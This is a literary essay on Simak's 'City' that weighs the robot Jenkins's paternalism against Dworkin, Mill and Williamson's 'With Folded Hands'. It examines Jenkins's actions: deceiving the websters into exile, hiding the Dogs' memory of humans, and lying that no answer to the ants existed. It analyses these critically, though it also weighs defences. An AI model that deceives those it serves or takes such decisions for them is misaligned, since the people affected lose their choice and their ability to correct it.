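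## The case that Jenkins decides too much for others

Jenkins could be kind, and even right about the danger, and still have had no right to settle the matter alone. This is usually called paternalism, but the word fits only part of what he does. According to the philosopher Gerald Dworkin in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, interfering with someone without their consent is paternalistic only if the sole reason is a belief that it will do that person good. A doctor who hides a diagnosis to spare a patient distress meets this condition, but one who locks a patient up to protect the neighbours does not.

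### Exile for the websters

The removal resembles the case of the locked-up patient. Jenkins took the websters away for the sake of the Dogs. He hoped the websters would do well in the new world, but that was not why he brought them there.

Jenkins's removal of the websters was close to exile, although a court that banishes someone normally names an offence and tells him that he is leaving. Only one webster had killed anything, and that was an accident. Jenkins moved the others because of what they might do, so the removal was more like quarantine, which confines blameless people because they may endanger others. Quarantine can be justified, but those who impose it owe the confined an explanation and normally answer to somebody.

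The websters agreed to play a guessing game, not to leave the Earth. Jenkins probably kept the plan from them because they might have refused, and he would then have had to drop it or use force. If so, he was never going to accept a refusal. In his defence, an honest request would have meant explaining war to people he had shielded from the idea for four thousand years. That would have been a serious reason a month earlier, but by the day of the picnic the websters had bows, so there was little left to shield them from, and Jenkins meant to explain himself that afternoon anyway.

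Nobody is in a position to overrule Jenkins. Joshua might argue, but he doesn't know about the plan. In "Aesop" Jenkins goes looking for the mutants, who have never shown much concern for anyone, and finds that they have gone. Yet he doesn't wake Jon Webster, the one man whose authority he has always accepted, who is asleep in Geneva. He apparently could have, since he wakes Webster in the next tale to ask about ants.

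Jon might have had an opinion about sending the people outside the city, some of whom were probably his descendants, to another world. One could reply that he had already given his answer when he said that humans should not interfere with the Dogs, but he decided this without thinking of those people.

### What became of them

The removal that looks permanent in "Aesop" need not have been, because Jenkins himself comes back in the next tale, after five thousand years by Coats's count. By then the Dogs have also learned to travel between worlds. None of the summaries mentions anyone offering the websters the same journey, and no websters are left when Jenkins returns.

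Brown (2019), in *Gone to the Dogs*, writes that the websters dealt with the cobblies and then "apparently" died out. Ewald's summary, *The Simple Way*, is vaguer, saying that the humans disappeared four thousand years before Jenkins's return. If Ewald is counting from their extinction, the websters lasted about a thousand years in the new world, and Jenkins stayed on for another four thousand with no humans to look after. If he is counting from the picnic, his figure is a thousand years short of the one that Coats and Brown give. Either way, they were gone before the trouble with the ants, since Ewald calls the Geneva sleepers the last remaining websters.

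No summary gives a cause for the extinction, so it would be unfair to blame Jenkins for it. A few hundred humans might have died out on the old Earth too. But he put them where no Dog or robot doctor could help them, without asking whether they would take that risk.

Their fate also weakens Sýkora's hopeful reading that humanity can go on forever by starting again on one world after another, since Simak describes one such restart that ended with everyone dead.

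### What the Dogs were not to know

Dworkin's definition fits Jenkins's treatment of the Dogs much better. He clouded their memory of humans for their benefit, without asking them. In "The Simple Way", Andrew, a ten-thousand-year-old wild robot, tells the Dogs' leader, Homer, that Jenkins hid the memory of Man so that the Dogs could start afresh. Andrew is neither a Dog nor a member of the Webster household, so he has little reason to flatter Jenkins. His account of the motive agrees with Jenkins's private thoughts in "Aesop".

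The obvious defence is that Jenkins made the Dogs more autonomous. A people who worship absent gods and wait for them to come home are not really running their own affairs, but they may start to if the gods are taken away.

This has some merit, but Jenkins could have cured the Dogs of worship by telling them what the Websters had been like. He had known one who could not leave his house to save a friend, and another who gave up on his species and chose to sleep for ever. The Dogs would have found it hard to go on praying to the Websters after hearing that. Instead, Jenkins removed their true beliefs along with the false one, and they then had to rely on him for whatever they knew about the past. Five thousand years after he has left them, when the ants become a threat, Homer still asks Jenkins what to do.

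Andrew's talk with Homer is also a small test of whether the secrecy was necessary. Homer learns who Man was, and neither Ewald nor Brown reports that he goes back to worshipping humans. But he is only one Dog, and the only humans left on Earth are asleep when he hears the story. Jenkins had feared that a whole people would revere humans who lived among them. The episode does show that the concealment could be undone, at least while someone who remembered was still around.

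Philosophers who dislike paternalism still allow some of it. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty*, thought that a passer-by may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, but that the man may cross once he knows the danger. This exception doesn't fit Jenkins, who had thousands of years to warn the Dogs. Dworkin, in an earlier essay also called "Paternalism" (1972), compared a parent's control over a child to a wager that the child will later see the sense of it. That comparison fits Jenkins better, because he thought of the Dogs as a young people who needed time to grow.

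The Dogs can never tell Jenkins whether he won the wager. In the Notes, Bounce, a scholar who has spent his life on the tales, holds that their explanation of cities is an ingenious improvisation to support an impossible idea. Rover suspects that the first tale is an ancient satire whose point is lost. According to Brown, the scholars particularly doubt the eighth tale, in which Andrew explains what Jenkins hid, partly because it feels unlike the others and partly because in it Dogs share a world with ants. So the Dogs have an account of how Jenkins deceived them, but because most of their experts think it is spurious, they can hardly thank or blame him for it.

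Jenkins is only partly responsible for this ignorance. At the end of "The Simple Way", the Dogs go to other worlds and the wild robots go to the stars, so the Dogs lose the last witnesses who could have corrected them. But the Dogs might have left with better knowledge if Jenkins had begun to share it earlier.

### The answer about the ants

Joe, one of the mutants, put a colony of ants under a dome so that it could stay active through the Wisconsin winters. The ants no longer had to start over every spring, and they developed an industry. Then Joe got bored, broke the dome and scattered them with his foot. By the time of "The Simple Way", the ants have put up a building as large as a township, and it is still growing. They also plant tiny flea-like devices on the animals, which summon the animals' robots to work on the building, and the robots cannot resist. Since the Dogs and other animals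 depend on robots for hands, the ants are taking over the animals' labour as well as their land.

When Jenkins wakes him, Jon suggests a poison bait that works slowly enough for the ants to carry it home. Jenkins thanks him and lets him go back to sleep. Jenkins then tells the Dogs that the websters had no answer, and the Dogs give up the Earth.

Jenkins lies to the Dogs, and it is hard to see why. He could have told them about the poison if they were certain to refuse it. If they might have accepted it, he made perhaps the most important decision in their history for them.

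One excuse for Jenkins is that the Dogs could not have used the answer anyway, but their neighbours, the wild robots, could probably have made a bait for ants. The robots had built Jenkins's new body and were able to leave for the stars. *The Simple Way* stresses that the Dogs have no chemistry and have killed nothing for five thousand years, "not even a flea". That may be true, but in "Aesop" they were still trying to improve their flea powder.

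A better excuse is that the knowledge itself was dangerous. A people can renounce poison and still include a few who would try it, and "Aesop" has a weasel and a wolf who would be tempted by easier ways to kill. Homer had also just learned what the websters once were, so he might have given a webster's advice more weight than it deserved. This is a good reason to withhold the recipe, but it doesn't explain why Jenkins said there was no answer at all. He could have told Homer that Jon's only suggestion was to kill the ants, without saying how.

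The best defence of Jenkins is that he was protecting the ants. They had a civilization of their own, and the bait would have wiped out whole colonies. If that would have been a massacre, the Dogs' consent could not have made it right, and Jenkins had no more duty to help than he would have had to help Peter poison a warren of rabbits. On this view the lie was not paternalism by Dworkin's definition, because it protected the ants from the Dogs. Brown's claim that the thought of mass killing horrified Jenkins fits this view. But the fear of what killing would do to the Dogs fits the story just as well, and Jenkins probably felt both.

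The lie also affects how much credit the Dogs deserve. Ewald praises them as a superior species that has learned to solve its problems by moving away, even if it loses its property. Sýkora says they leave because they do not want to break the commandment against killing. Both credit the Dogs with a choice that Jenkins had made for them. The Dogs gave up their world believing that nobody knew how to save it. They might well have done the same if Jenkins had told them about the poison, and they would then have deserved great credit.

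Ordinary readers have raised similar objections. In *City Question 7*, a book club's online discussion of the tale, one reader argues that Jenkins's refusal to share the answer was itself a decision about which side would win, and sees nothing noble in it. Another points out that the Dogs were safe because they could move to the cobbly worlds. That is a fair reply about lives, but the Dogs and all the other animals still lost their home. A third complains that Jenkins becomes a kind of superhero who makes nearly all the crucial decisions in the book. This is close to the truth from "Aesop" onward, but it exaggerates his role in the book as a whole, since Tyler Webster spared Fowler and Jon Webster closed Geneva.

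### Why Campbell turned the story down

Campbell may have been among the first readers to dislike the surrender to the ants, though the evidence is thin. Asked many years later why Campbell had rejected the story, Simak remembered a letter saying that "he thought we had enough of the series", and he took Campbell at his word. Silverberg reports that other writers suspected instead that Campbell would not print a story so hopeless for the humans of Earth, in which they passively hand over the planet. Silverberg adds that Campbell may simply have found the ending too bleak and inconclusive for a famous series.

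Sýkora goes further and thinks that Campbell objected to the story because it does not put humans at the centre. As support, he cites Campbell's earlier rejection of "Desertion", which David Wixon, Simak's friend and literary executor, discovered in Simak's journals. But Wixon calls the reason for that initial rejection a mystery, and wonders whether Campbell was holding the story until the series was ready for it. Sýkora admits that his explanation needs more research in Simak and Campbell's letters.

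Campbell did print "Desertion" in the end, which counts against the theory. He also printed "Paradise", in which most of the human race gives up being human, and "Aesop", in which a robot clears nearly all the rest off the Earth, so he was not very squeamish about human decline. Simak's version is the only one based on a letter from Campbell, though the letter was recalled after many years. Astounding had already run seven of these stories when Campbell wrote it. Simak's explanation is the likelier one, though Campbell may have had more than one reason.

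### The humanoids of "With Folded Hands"

Five months before "Aesop", Astounding published a story about far worse guardians, Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (July 1947). Machines called humanoids arrive in a small town with orders to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They forbid anything risky, until people have nothing left to do but sit, and they operate on the brain of anyone who is unhappy about it. This is paternalism in Dworkin's full sense, since the humanoids restrict people for their own good. Jenkins, by contrast, lets the websters hunt, shows Peter how to make a better bow and takes them to a place where they may get hurt. He can also doubt himself. He is most like the humanoids in how he treats the Dogs. The humanoids operate on their own inventor, who afterwards believes that he only imagined inventing them, and the Dogs of the Notes are just as wrong about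 where robots came from. Jenkins relied on patience rather than surgery, but in both stories the victims lose the knowledge they would need in order to complain.

### Alone at Webster House

Jenkins does not go with the Dogs when they leave the Earth. Ewald, in *Epilog*, describes him staying behind at Webster House with its memories, while the ants' building covers all of the world except the hill and about five acres around it. Many thousands of years later, he notices a crack in the building's wall and goes to look. The ants have vanished. Inside are only enormous anthills, each topped with an ornament in the shape of a kicking foot.

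The ants, then, remembered what Joe did to them and put a reminder of it on top of everything they built. It is a strange thing to honour, but unlike the Dogs, they knew what had happened to them. The ants' disappearance also left the Earth free again. The Dogs could perhaps have come home if anyone had told them, but Ewald mentions no message and no returning Dogs, and Jenkins has only some meadow mice for company.

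Wixon has suggested that Jenkins is himself one of the book's failures, and a good deal supports this. The websters he saved are extinct, the Dogs have lost the Earth, and the family he served survives, if at all, asleep in Geneva. But the peace seems to have survived these losses. In the Notes the pups still have to ask what a war is, and Jenkins cared more about peace than about who owned the planet. If he failed, it was mainly as a companion. He had managed the lives of two peoples for thousands of years and told them so little that hardly anyone was left who knew him well.

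Andrew, another robot, is the nearest Jenkins has to an equal, and once told Homer what Jenkins had kept quiet about. He lands near the house in a starship and invites Jenkins to come to the stars, where he can serve again. Jenkins accepts, but he is sad to go and cannot bring himself to say goodbye. Ewald quotes his wish that he could weep, which a robot cannot do. In "Hobbies" Jenkins had asked Jon Webster to take over leading others, and Webster had refused. Now Andrew finds work for him, and for once Jenkins does not have to decide where he is needed.
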